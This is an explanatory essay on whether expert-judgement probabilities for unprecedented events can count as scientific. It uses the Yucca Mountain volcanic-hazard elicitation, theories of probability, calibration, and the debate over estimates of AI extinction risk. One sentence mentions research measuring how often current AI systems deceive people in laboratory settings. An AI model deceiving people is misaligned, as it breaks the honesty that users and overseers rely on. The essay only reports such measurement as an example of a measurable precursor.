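# Can judgement-based risk estimates be scientific when there are no past cases to check them against?

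## What a judgement-based risk estimate is

A judgement-based risk estimate is a probability based at least partly on a person's beliefs, not only on counted cases or accepted theory. Engineers, regulators, insurers and governments use these estimates when they must make decisions about events that have never happened, or have happened too rarely for anyone to measure how often they occur. They have been used in nuclear safety and spaceflight for decades. Intelligence analysts produce them for wars and coups, and in recent years people have begun to publish them for catastrophes that AI might cause. Critics call the estimates unscientific because there are no past cases to check them against. Defenders reply that weather forecasters, economists and doctors work under similar limits.

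Ten experts made a judgement-based risk estimate for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to bury high-level radioactive waste. They estimated how likely it was that a dike, a sheet of magma that forces its way through rock, would cut through the repository. Their mean estimate in 1996 was 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about 1 chance in 60 million each year, according to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008). The repository had not been built, so there was no record of dikes cutting through it.

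The counted data were thin. Perry and Youngs (2002), in *The Geologic Basis for Volcanic Hazard Assessment*, list three episodes of small basaltic eruptions within 50 km of the mountain during the Quaternary, roughly the last 2.6 million years. Theory had to supply the step from an eruption somewhere nearby to a dike through the repository. As *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* explains, the analysts divided the region into squares one kilometre wide. For each square $i$ they took a yearly rate of volcanic events, $\lambda_i$, and the probability $q_i$ that a dike from an event there would be long enough, and run in the right direction, to reach the repository. Adding up the products gives the yearly frequency:

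$$f=\sum_i \lambda_i q_i$$

Belief covered whatever the eruptions and the theory left open. Each expert's view went into a logic tree, a branching diagram in which every fork is an open question and every branch carries a weight. George Walker allowed for anything from no undiscovered volcanic events to four times as many as geologists had observed. Michael Sheridan left open whether the volcanic event at Lathrop Wells, near the site, had ended at all. Each path $b$ through a tree yields its own frequency $f_b$, and the expert's mean is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the weight $w_b$ of its path:

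$$\bar f=\sum_b w_b f_b$$

The experts had the same evidence, but their estimates differed widely. Wendell Duffield's mean was 1.6 in a billion a year and George Thompson's was 33 in a billion, about twenty times as high. For at least seven of the ten, though, the largest source of uncertainty was the statistical difficulty of estimating a rate from so few events.

"No past cases" can mean three different things, and all three apply at Yucca Mountain. First, the event itself, a dike cutting through a repository, has never occurred. Waiting will not help, so someone has to build the probability from things that have occurred, such as eruptions and dikes, and trust the theory that connects them. Second, eruptions near the mountain have occurred, but too rarely for a precise estimate of their rate. Statistics can still give a range, but a wide one. If three events happen in some period, the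 usual 90% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.8 to 7.8 events per period, almost a factor of ten. Third, older eruptions may have happened under conditions that no longer hold. The panel looked mainly at the past 5 million years, and counting eruptions can't settle whether one from 4 million years ago bears on the next, because that depends on the earth's crust. For Bruce Crowe, the choice of time window contributed more uncertainty than anything else. A critic who says that there are no data is therefore right about dikes through repositories but exaggerates about eruptions.

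### Which readings of probability cover a single event

The meaning of the "1 in 60 million" depends on what one means by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the main interpretations. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. This works for births or large numbers of coin tosses, but not for a single case. A coin tossed only once has landed heads either always or never, so its probability of heads would be 1 or 0. A coin that nobody ever tosses would have no probability of heads, and the dike is in the same position.

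Richard von Mises, who developed a more careful version of the frequency theory, defined probability as the value that the proportion approaches in an endless series of trials. He accepted that, under this definition, the "probability of death" of a single person has "no meaning at all for us". Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, considers imagining the weather repeated across many universes and calls this "closer to science fiction than to real science", since nobody can observe more than one universe. The same objection applies to defining the probability of a single case by imagining the history of Nevada run again and again.

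The propensity reading makes probability a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. Karl Popper developed it to make sense of statements about single radium atoms. Some versions tie the tendency to long series of repetitions, which again excludes unrepeatable events. Others attach it to one occasion, so the rock under Yucca Mountain may well have some definite tendency to produce a dike this year. The strength of that tendency is hard to find out, because geologists have only one such mountain to study, whereas physicists can count decays among enormous numbers of radium atoms that they have good reason to think alike. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about single-case propensities are untestable, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use this reading to show that estimates of unprecedented risks are scientific.

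The remaining interpretation of probability is degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A person can name such a price even if the event has never happened before. When experts give a single number for an unprecedented event, it is therefore nearly always a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses a degree of belief and obeys the rules of probability. It is always a particular person's probability, and it depends on what that person knew.

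### Randomness and ignorance

The Yucca Mountain figure combines two interpretations of probability. For each path of a logic tree, $f_b$ is the frequency with which dikes would cut the site if that path had the geology right, and the weight $w_b$ is a degree of belief that it does. Statisticians use the word "aleatory" for randomness in the process itself, such as the scatter of eruptions over time, and "epistemic" for ignorance about how things stand, such as how many old volcanoes lie buried near the mountain. Drilling can reduce this ignorance, but it can't reveal the year of the next eruption. Some probabilities express only ignorance about something already settled, such as whether Osama bin Laden was in his compound when it was raided in 2011. Dawid quotes President Obama, who said after the raid that it had been "a 55/45 situation".

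The kind of uncertainty behind a probability does not matter for a single bet, but it affects how the probability should change with new evidence. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another knows nothing about it. Both give heads a probability of 0.5. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the person who is certain has no reason to change this estimate, while the other should now give a probability close to 0.75 (Laplace's rule of succession gives 76/102).

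Whether uncertainty is put down to randomness or to ignorance also depends on what people know. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that improved predictions of roulette results, and they used it successfully in casinos (Höltgen 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*). The uncertainty that other gamblers saw as randomness was therefore partly due to their own ignorance.

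New data can widen a judgement-based estimate instead of narrowing it, as happened at Yucca Mountain. An aerial magnetic survey in 1999 suggested that there were more buried volcanoes than the panel had assumed, and a new elicitation began in 2004. Drilling and dating then showed that most of the buried basalt was from the Miocene, which ended about 5 million years ago. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation*, the new distribution ran from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷ a year between its 5th and 95th percentiles. It overlapped the 1996 distribution but was broader, with a slightly higher mean and a slightly lower median. The experts had learned where the old volcanoes were, but they had also come to consider more models of how volcanoes behave.

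### What the betting argument secures

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and de Finetti used bets to argue that probabilities should obey rules even if they are only somebody's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and also believes its denial to degree 0.51. By the price definition, this person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the person pays $1.02, gets back $1 and loses 2 cents whatever happens. If both degrees of belief are 0.49, a bookmaker can buy the two bets from the person for 98 cents and collect $1, so the person again loses 2 cents.

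A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Dutch book theorem is that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to one, and a converse theorem is that nobody whose degrees of belief follow the rules is. Philosophers call beliefs that follow the rules coherent.

The bets need not be practical. Before the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, although he probably could not have used the money. Any bet on a catastrophe has the same problem. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for the bet, whether or not any money changes hands.

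Coherence is still a weak demand. Suppose one assessor gives a probability of 0.5 that a dike will cut through the repository next year and 0.5 that none will. Another gives 0.000000017 to a dike and the remainder to no dike. Their probabilities for a dike differ by a factor of almost thirty million, but no bookmaker can extract a sure profit from either assessor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that coherence does for degrees of belief what consistency does for ordinary beliefs, and that an "analogue of truth" is still missing. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. But moving from 0.51 for a statement and 0.51 for its negation to 0.50 for each already counts as such an improvement, and it doesn't show whether the statement is true.

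### Calibration and validation

The missing yardstick has to come from outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that of the events given 20% about 20% happen. Höltgen uses a more general definition for any finite set of forecasts: the probabilities should add up to the number of events that occur,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i=\sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it does not. Somebody who gives 10% to each of 200 events and 30% to each of another 100 should see about 50 of the 300 happen. The comparison is with what happened, so it does not require anyone to believe in a "true" probability behind each event.

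Validation means comparing what a method would have predicted with what happened. It requires validation cases, which are past events of the kind the method predicts, with known outcomes.

Passing the simplest calibration test proves little. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who says 50% every evening. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has noticed nothing about the weather. Dawid therefore tightens the test: the forecasts should also match the frequencies on any subset of days that the forecaster could have picked out in advance, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters work from the same information and both pass every test of this sort, their forecasts must converge as the number of days grows without limit, even if they started from quite different personal beliefs. This convergence depends on a long run of outcomes, so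 no such constraint applies when there are none.

Coherence is no substitute for calibration. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) compares a coherent judge to a metre rule that is really 99 cm long and gives the same wrong reading every time. Coherence is still worth having, because an incoherent judge is like an elastic rule and cannot be systematically calibrated. But studies by Wright and other colleagues in 1988 and 1994 measured both qualities in the same people and found no relation between them. For events in the far future, Wright and colleagues conclude that an analyst can ensure only coherence.

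### One driver's accident risk

Counted frequencies and personal judgement are not entirely separate, because a frequency is always a frequency within some group, and someone has to judge which past cases are similar enough to the present one to belong in that group. The group is called the reference class.

Suppose an insurer wants the probability that Sam, who is 23, will have a car accident next year. Say that 5 in 100 of all drivers have one, 9 in 100 of drivers under 25, and 3 in 100 of drivers with mileage as low as Sam's. These figures are invented, but real ones also vary by group. Sam belongs to all three groups, and the data do not determine which group's frequency is his probability. The insurer can look at young drivers with low mileage, then add Sam's town, his car and his night shifts. Each addition makes the group more like Sam but smaller, until it contains only Sam, and next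 year has not happened yet. Dawid, who uses a similar example about Sam's risk of dying within 12 months, sees little evidence that the frequency settles to a stable value as the group narrows.

One class need not contain another. If Sam is about to drive over a dangerous mountain pass, we could estimate his risk of an accident from his own accident rate on all roads or from the rate of all drivers on that pass. Dawid makes this point with a student, Karl, who might fail a statistics exam. Karl's failure rate across all subjects and the whole class's failure rate in statistics are both sensible measures of his risk, but they usually differ.

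Such choices are easy to miss once the number is published. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to a testing company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes, so the upper limit for a broad group had been used as her individual probability.

Treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not remove the difficulty. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the propensity and subjectivist readings also face it. Someone who wants their beliefs about Sam to follow the statistics must still decide which statistics to use. Dawid's condition for applying a group's frequency to an individual is that we have no information that sets the individual apart from the rest of the group, but we nearly always have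 some for a real person.

So the insurer's figure contains judgement too. But unlike the Yucca Mountain panel, the insurer can check its figure against outcomes. If it insures 10,000 drivers like Sam and settles on 6%, it expects 600 accidents. If there are 900, it will know within a year that the rate or the class was wrong. At the panel's estimate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ a year, someone would have to watch the mountain for about 60 million years to expect a single dike.

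## The objection that such estimates are unscientific

Nobody will wait 60 million years to find out whether the Yucca Mountain panel was right. Critics of judgement-based estimates start from cases like this one, and their objection has a simple form:

1. A probability is scientific only if it follows from counted cases or accepted theory, or if someone can compare it with outcomes.
2. A judgement-based estimate of an unprecedented event does not follow from counted cases or accepted theory, and nobody can compare it with outcomes.
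3. So the estimate is not scientific.

Critics usually add that competent people with the same evidence give very different estimates. This supports the second premise, because if the data and the theory determined the answer, people who knew both would give similar estimates.

The objection contains three charges: the number does not come from data, nobody can test it, and experts disagree about it. Any of these can be true without the others. A farmer who judges the chance of rain by looking at the sky uses no data set, but he can keep notes for a few months and check whether it rains on 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance. Estimates of the chance that an asteroid ends civilisation draw on data and physics, but nobody can check them against a series of such impacts. A panel may agree on a number only because its members share a mistake.

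Each charge can be checked with different evidence. To find out how far a number comes from data, an analyst can mark which inputs are counts, theory or belief, and then vary the beliefs. If the result hardly moves, the charge has little force. The best test of an estimate would be the event itself, but an analyst can also use outcomes that concern one part of the estimate, or the results of similar forecasts by the same people. To find out why people disagree, an analyst can give them all the same evidence, let them exchange reasons, and ask them again in different words. If their answers converge, they had known different things, and if not, the differences come from something the shared evidence does not settle.

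### Past cases, theory and judgement

The fullest current version of the objection concerns the risk that AI causes human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: point to past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that there are no past cases or theory to use for extinction caused by AI, and that judgement alone is not enough.

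They give asteroid impact as an exception among the risks to humanity's survival, because data and theory together do yield an estimate there. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. Let $\lambda(E)$ be the number of impacts per year that release at least the energy $E$. The small impacts show how $\lambda$ falls as $E$ grows, and analysts extend that relationship to a threshold $E_c$, the energy at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, indicate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and make agriculture collapse. For a rare event, the probability over $T$ years is then approximately

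$$p\approx T\,\lambda(E_c)$$

Nobody has seen an asteroid impact of that size, so the estimate has no validation case. A simple version of the objection, that every estimate without a validation case is unscientific, would rule it out too. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's version, the estimate is acceptable because they ask for a justification that a sceptic can follow.

Data alone would not have been enough, as the blogger titotal shows with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law, a curve on which larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate. Titotal extended the curve to the whole human population, got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, and advises nobody to take that number seriously.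 The data cover about three orders of magnitude of deaths, and the extension adds seven more. The exponent, which describes how steeply the curve falls, varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion ($10^{1.5\times 7}$). Asteroid researchers can extend their curve with more confidence because they study a physical system, while terrorists change their methods.

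As titotal points out, even the asteroid estimate covers only the chance that a large asteroid is on course for the earth, not the chance that people deflect it, which can't be reliably estimated from data. So the probability of extinction by asteroid already includes a judgement about human behaviour.

Forecasters of AI risk have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. Several researchers have taken a theoretical approach, estimating how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this far shakier than the asteroid model, and it does not address loss of control.

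Narayanan and Kapoor deny that judgement, the remaining basis for an estimate, is an independent source of knowledge. They argue that a person's hunch must come from past cases or from some theory of how things work, even if the person can't spell it out, so a hunch has no basis where both are missing. They also use a thought experiment about scoring to argue that a good track record wouldn't justify trusting a forecaster's estimates of rare risks, because no feasible track record would expose someone who exaggerates them.

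The strength of this objection depends on how far a reference class is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, since even a car insurer must choose a reference class by intuition. They suggest that an insurer's risk estimates might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which the insurer can tolerate. The Yucca Mountain experts had less to go on, but they did have a few eruptions and a theory of dikes, so the second premise of the objection is only partly true of their estimate. The premise is much closer to true for AI extinction, where belief has to cover the most important steps as well as the gaps between data points.

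The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) distinguishes proximate estimates, which concern things researchers can measure now, from the ultimate estimate. For COVID, epidemiologists had models that led from a proximate estimate, the hospitalisation rate, to the ultimate one, the infection fatality rate, and they could check those models against deaths. AI researchers can also measure proximate things, such as how often current AI systems deceive people in laboratory conditions, but they have no model that leads from such a measurement to a probability of extinction.

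### Whether a single event can have a probability at all

Some critics go further and say that nobody should give a probability for an event that happens only once. Scott Alexander answers them in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

Alexander first argues that a percentage can express differences that words blur. Suppose a team of experts concludes that people are very unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. Trips to Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy by then are also very unlikely, but the laws of physics would have to be wrong for anyone to reach Andromeda. Alexander also denies that percentages are too precise. He cites studies in which superforecasters, people chosen for their measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave figures such as 23%, and the events happened closer to 23% of the time than to 20%.

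He also distinguishes a probability from the amount of knowledge behind it, since someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin will both give heads 50%. People already accept this in ordinary speech. A philosopher who has studied religion all her life and a teenager who has hardly thought about it may both answer "I'm not sure" when asked whether God exists, and we have to ask separately how much thought went into each answer.

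Alexander's main argument is that when Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, gives a president a 17% chance of being impeached, there is no reason to deny that 17% is the chance of the event. The team's forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relies on the team's numbers will do better in the long run than one who picks numbers at random. If a critic insists on another word, Alexander is happy to call the number a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

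This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that single events cannot have probabilities, but it is less helpful for defending estimates of AI extinction. Alexander gives his own shmrobability of 20% that AI destroys all humans before 2100, but this number lacks the support that made the 17% useful, which came from a large number of questions with known answers and from agreement among forecasters. Alexander accepts that people should treat such a number as more tentative than one about impeachment or the weather, but still thinks that a number is the best way to express the opinion.

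He adds that someone who knew nothing about the subject should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd show that they do know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. He is right that their reaction shows some knowledge, but the 50% figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A person who knows nothing and distinguishes three outcomes (AI destroys humanity, something else does, nothing does) would by the same reasoning give each a third, so total ignorance does not determine a probability.

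Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander on the principle. They object that current estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are unreliable and lack justification, though in theory this could change. Their objection applies to public policy, where they think a government owes citizens reasons. The Cosmos Institute essay also accepts subjective probabilities as an aid to thinking. However, it objects to taking a number that is only shorthand for an opinion and multiplying it by the value of all future lives to decide where money goes, because a number used that way has to meet the standards for such calculations. Alexander's argument from language supports using these numbers only as shorthand.

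### What disagreement among experts proves

The same essay emphasises how widely the estimates differ. It reports figures for extinction by AI from 0% to above 99%, and a mean of about 14% among AI researchers in a survey. It argues that if cardiologists had the same training and the same scans of the same patient, but some put the probability of heart failure at 0.1% and others at 99%, we would conclude that something was wrong with the cardiologists.

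Critics made this argument about other risks before it was applied to AI. In *On the Moral and Intellectual Bankruptcy of Risk Analysis*, the philosopher Don Howard objected to formal risk analysis of experiments that make dangerous pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. He wrote that the elaborate formal apparatus gives an impression of rigour, while the conclusions vary so widely that one can justify almost any policy.

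The comparison with cardiologists is weaker than it looks, because cardiologists see what happens to their patients. A doctor who kept saying 99% about patients who stayed healthy would soon notice, and such feedback brings doctors' estimates closer together. Without it, even careful people can continue to disagree widely, so their disagreement adds little to the objection that nobody can test the estimates. The size of the disagreement also depends on whose estimates are included. The range from 0% to 99% comes from the most extreme public figures, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who puts the risk at zero. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of AI experts' estimates in one long forecasting tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. That is still a factor of almost 50, compared with about 20 between two geologists on the Yucca Mountain panel.

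The spread does show that many of the estimates are too inaccurate to guide action. If one expert says 0.25% and another says 12%, they cannot both be close, and a government would act very differently depending on which it followed. The spread does not show that every estimate is wrong, or that the average is. But a policymaker who consults a single expert will get an answer that depends heavily on the choice of expert.

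An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which titotal describes, is more troubling than the spread, because people from the same population gave very different estimates when asked differently. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity goes extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

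Titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to drift towards numbers people have just seen. People rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life, so a question about percentages may push answers up, while examples of freak accidents may push them down. The experiment doesn't show which answer was nearer the truth, but at least one must be wrong by orders of magnitude. The respondents were members of the public, and an expert who has thought about the question for years may be less easily influenced. Anyone defending an expert's figure should still test whether rewording the question changes it.

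The blogger and machine-learning researcher vmasrani goes further in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, criticising a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the overall view of experts that there is roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Vmasrani imagines a second expert who puts the chance at 0.00001%, and a third who claims more expertise than either and says it is over a thousand times greater than one half. He argues that all three have offered a feeling instead of an argument, and that anyone could defend any number this way.

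He slightly overstates the case, since the rules of probability exclude the third expert's number, which is greater than 1, though they give no basis for choosing between the other two. But Ord's figure is a report of what a community of specialists believes, and Alexander argues that such reports have a legitimate use. Saying that a well-informed scientist puts the risk at 20% is like saying that climatologists believe the world is warming. The listener learns that people who know the subject have found some arguments convincing, and where to look for those arguments. How much weight the report deserves depends on whether these people really know the subject, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people who forecast AI extinction do.

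### Deciding without a number

If the numbers are so poor, giving none may seem better. The Cosmos Institute essay notes that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, choose cheap, reversible measures, and set thresholds of observable harm at which they will do more.

A common reply is that a decision implies an estimate even when nobody states one. Vmasrani quotes an earlier piece in which Alexander imagines a flying saucer approaching the United States. The president has no model of alien visits, but he will probably put the army on alert and will not alert banana plantations. Alexander concludes that the president thinks an attack is more likely than a request for bananas.

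Vmasrani rejects the inference. He argues that people decide by thinking up options, criticising them, and keeping the one that best survives. The president rejects the option of alerting the banana plantations because it would achieve nothing, and he needs no probabilities to see that. Vmasrani also points out that this method produces new options, unlike a calculation over a fixed list. For example, a friend who wonders whether to leave his job may do better to ask for part-time work.

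Both have part of the truth. "That would achieve nothing" is already a judgement about what is likely to happen, so criticism does not get rid of judgements of likelihood. But such a judgement can be much vaguer than a number. Suppose that a measure costs $C$ and would certainly prevent a loss $L$ that otherwise happens with probability $p$. Someone who cares only about average costs should pay for it if

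$$pL>C,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a loss of $1 trillion acts as if the chance of that loss were below 1 in 1,000. The refusal does not show whether the government puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 billion. It may also have refused for a reason unrelated to the chance of loss, such as the law or the unfairness of who would pay. So a decision usually gives only an upper or lower limit on the estimate behind it, and only if we assume something about what the decider values.

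The reply does have force against critics who think they have avoided unsupported estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, so they do not need a precise probability to justify those policies. But they also write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk. That is a comparative judgement about an event with no past cases, and it needs support just as a percentage does.

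### Five standards for a scientific estimate

Whether it follows that such estimates are unscientific depends on what "scientific" requires, and the same estimate can meet one standard and fail another. The panel's figure of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ a year for a dike at Yucca Mountain can serve as a test case.

Karl Popper held that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He knew that probability statements are a problem for this standard, because no finite set of results strictly contradicts a probability between 0 and 1. A fair coin can land tails 100 times in a row, though the chance is only about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so even that run would not strictly contradict the claim that the coin is fair. Popper proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists should treat a result as a refutation if the hypothesis makes it improbable enough.

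Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, show how to test experts' probability judgements. An expert gives a range for each of ten unknown quantities and is 90% sure that each range contains the true value. We should expect one miss. If the expert's probabilities are right and the quantities are independent, the probability of three or more misses is 0.07, of four or more about 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. The ten judgements together therefore form a hypothesis that the facts can count against, although a single judgement would not.

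By Popper's rule, observation could refute the Yucca Mountain estimate if it is far too low, but not if it is too high. The panel's estimate puts the chance of a dike in the next century at 1.7 in a million, so a dike would refute it by any ordinary convention. A century without a dike would be almost no evidence for the estimate, because the probability of that is 99.9998% if the panel is right and still 99.8% if the true rate is a thousand times higher. Even a gross underestimate would therefore probably go undetected. A 30% estimate of an AI catastrophe is harder still to test, because neither outcome would be improbable enough to refute it. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but weather forecasters make a new forecast every day, and those forecasts can be checked together.

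The parts of the estimate come closer to meeting Popper's standard than the whole does. The panel had assumed certain numbers of buried volcanoes, and a magnetic survey and drilling could show those assumptions wrong. The Cosmos Institute essay recommends that AI researchers likewise state conjectures about how models will behave and try to refute them.

Two philosophers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, proposed a more permissive standard. Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, start from the idea that science explains and predicts objectively. In an exact science, explanation and prediction have the same logical structure, so the laws that explain last year's eclipse also predict the next one. In an inexact science they do not, so a scientist may predict by methods that would not serve as explanations, including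 expert judgement and simulation. The 1960 RAND edition, by Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, counts engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, describe personal and tacit knowledge, the kind that experts cannot fully put into words, as crucial to Helmer's approach.

The Yucca Mountain estimate does well by this standard, because ten geologists used what they knew about volcanoes to go beyond what the data settled. But the standard assumes that there is expertise on the question, and Colson and Cooke describe where that assumption fails. Their ideal subject for expert judgement is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in theory but not in practice, and for which they have related measurements in animals. At the other extreme is the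 behaviour of a god. They also warn that there may be no predictive expertise where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Dikes are close to the toxicity example, but the risk of human extinction from AI depends on what companies, governments and AI systems will do.

In *Is Risk Analysis Scientific?*, Hansson and Aven (2014) judge the field as a whole by its subject matter, by whether it develops the best available knowledge about that subject, and by the norms and values that guide its investigations. They conclude that risk analysis is a science if it consists mainly of knowledge about risks and methods for assessing and managing them. They also separate the evidence, which experts supply, from the decision, which depends on values as well.

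A scientific field can still produce an unscientific estimate, and Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, treat the status of single assessments as a separate question. They recall that Alvin Weinberg and Robert Cumming, writing when the Society for Risk Analysis began, did not consider risk assessment a scientific method if judged by how accurately it predicts. Weinberg and Cumming regarded predicting very rare events as "trans-scientific", meaning that the question can be put to science but science cannot answer it. Aven and colleagues propose a different measure. If an assessment describes what people know and do not know, it should be sound, useful for the decision, reliable (repeating it gives the same result) and valid (it describes what it claims to describe).

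The evidence for the Yucca Mountain figure's reliability is mixed. The experts differed so much that a single expert's estimate would have been unreliable. The second elicitation produced a distribution that overlapped the first, which is encouraging, but the experts had new data by then, so it was not a pure repetition. Validity is harder to establish. If the figure describes the experts' beliefs, testing its validity would mean comparing it with those beliefs, and as Colson and Cooke note, elicitation is the only way to find out what they are.

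Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on expert judgement for nuclear safety, proposed conditions in 1991 that apply directly to a panel. Hanea, Smiljanic and Daughtry, in *Structured expert judgement elicitation*, call them necessary but not sufficient for a scientific method:

- Accountability: reviewers can see the data and the calculations and reproduce the result.
- Empirical control: the experts also answer seed questions, questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and the organisers score them.
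- Neutrality: the method of scoring and combining the answers encourages experts to state what they really believe.
- Fairness: nobody prejudges the experts before the scores are in.

Empirical control is the demanding requirement. Hanea and colleagues applied it in Australia in 2023, when they asked ten experts 72 questions about what share of the food poisoning caused by various germs comes from different foods. The experts also answered 12 seed questions, whose answers were known to the researchers. Each expert then received a calibration score between 0 and 1, the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would do at least this badly by chance. The best expert scored 0.64 and the two worst about 0.0001. Six of the ten scored below 0.05. All ten had relevant professional backgrounds, so their credentials would not have revealed the difference.

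The Yucca Mountain estimate is strong on accountability. Readers can look up what weight each expert gave to each branch of a logic tree, whereas Hanea and colleagues named their experts but did not link them to answers. However, a logic tree does not provide empirical control, which is Cooke's second condition. Without questions that have known answers, the estimate fails that condition however carefully the experts reasoned, because only such questions can show how far their confidence in their weights is justified.

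The strictest standard comes from criminal justice. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed forensic methods in which an examiner judges whether two samples, such as fingerprints, have the same source. The council accepted the use of judgement but asked for studies in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples for which the organisers know the right answers, so that courts can learn how often examiners go wrong. It held that long experience and professional confidence could not replace such studies. The council found that fingerprint comparison met this standard, despite a rate of false matches it considered substantial, and that bite-mark comparison did not.

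Cooke would accept a panel that had done well on seed questions from volcanology. But the council's standard requires error rates for the task itself, and nobody can measure how often geologists are wrong about dikes through repositories. At most, organisers could give the experts the early record of other volcanic fields, hide the later eruptions and count how often the experts misjudged them. That would give error rates for judgements about eruptions, but would not test judgements about the path of the dike.

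## Where judgement enters when there is an analytical model

Engineers usually estimate the probability of an accident by splitting it into steps, giving each step a probability and combining them, rather than by asking an expert about the whole accident. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Judgement still matters here, though perhaps less than it did at Yucca Mountain, because much of the work is counting and arithmetic. The easiest way to see how much it matters is to look at a model small enough to work by hand.

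### A plant with two safeguards

Suppose that a cooling pipe at an imaginary chemical plant bursts with probability 1 in 100 a year. A shut-off valve and a back-up pump protect the plant, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. The plant explodes only if the pipe bursts and both safeguards fail. If the failures are independent of one another, the yearly probability of an explosion is

$$p=0.01\times 0.01\times 0.01=10^{-6}$$

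or 1 in a million. Nobody has to have seen an explosion to calculate this, because bursts and single failures are common enough to count.

But some causes knock out both safeguards at once. A flood could reach the valve and the pump together, or one technician could have wired both wrongly. Let $\beta$ be the share of each safeguard's failures that hit both, $q$ the chance that a given safeguard fails, and $\lambda$ the yearly probability of a burst. Then

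$$p=\lambda\left[\beta q+\big((1-\beta)q\big)^2\right]$$

The first term in the brackets covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If an engineer judges $\beta$ to be 5%, the answer is about 5.9 in a million. At 20% it is about 21 in a million. All three calculations use the same counted frequencies and differ only in the judgement about dependence.

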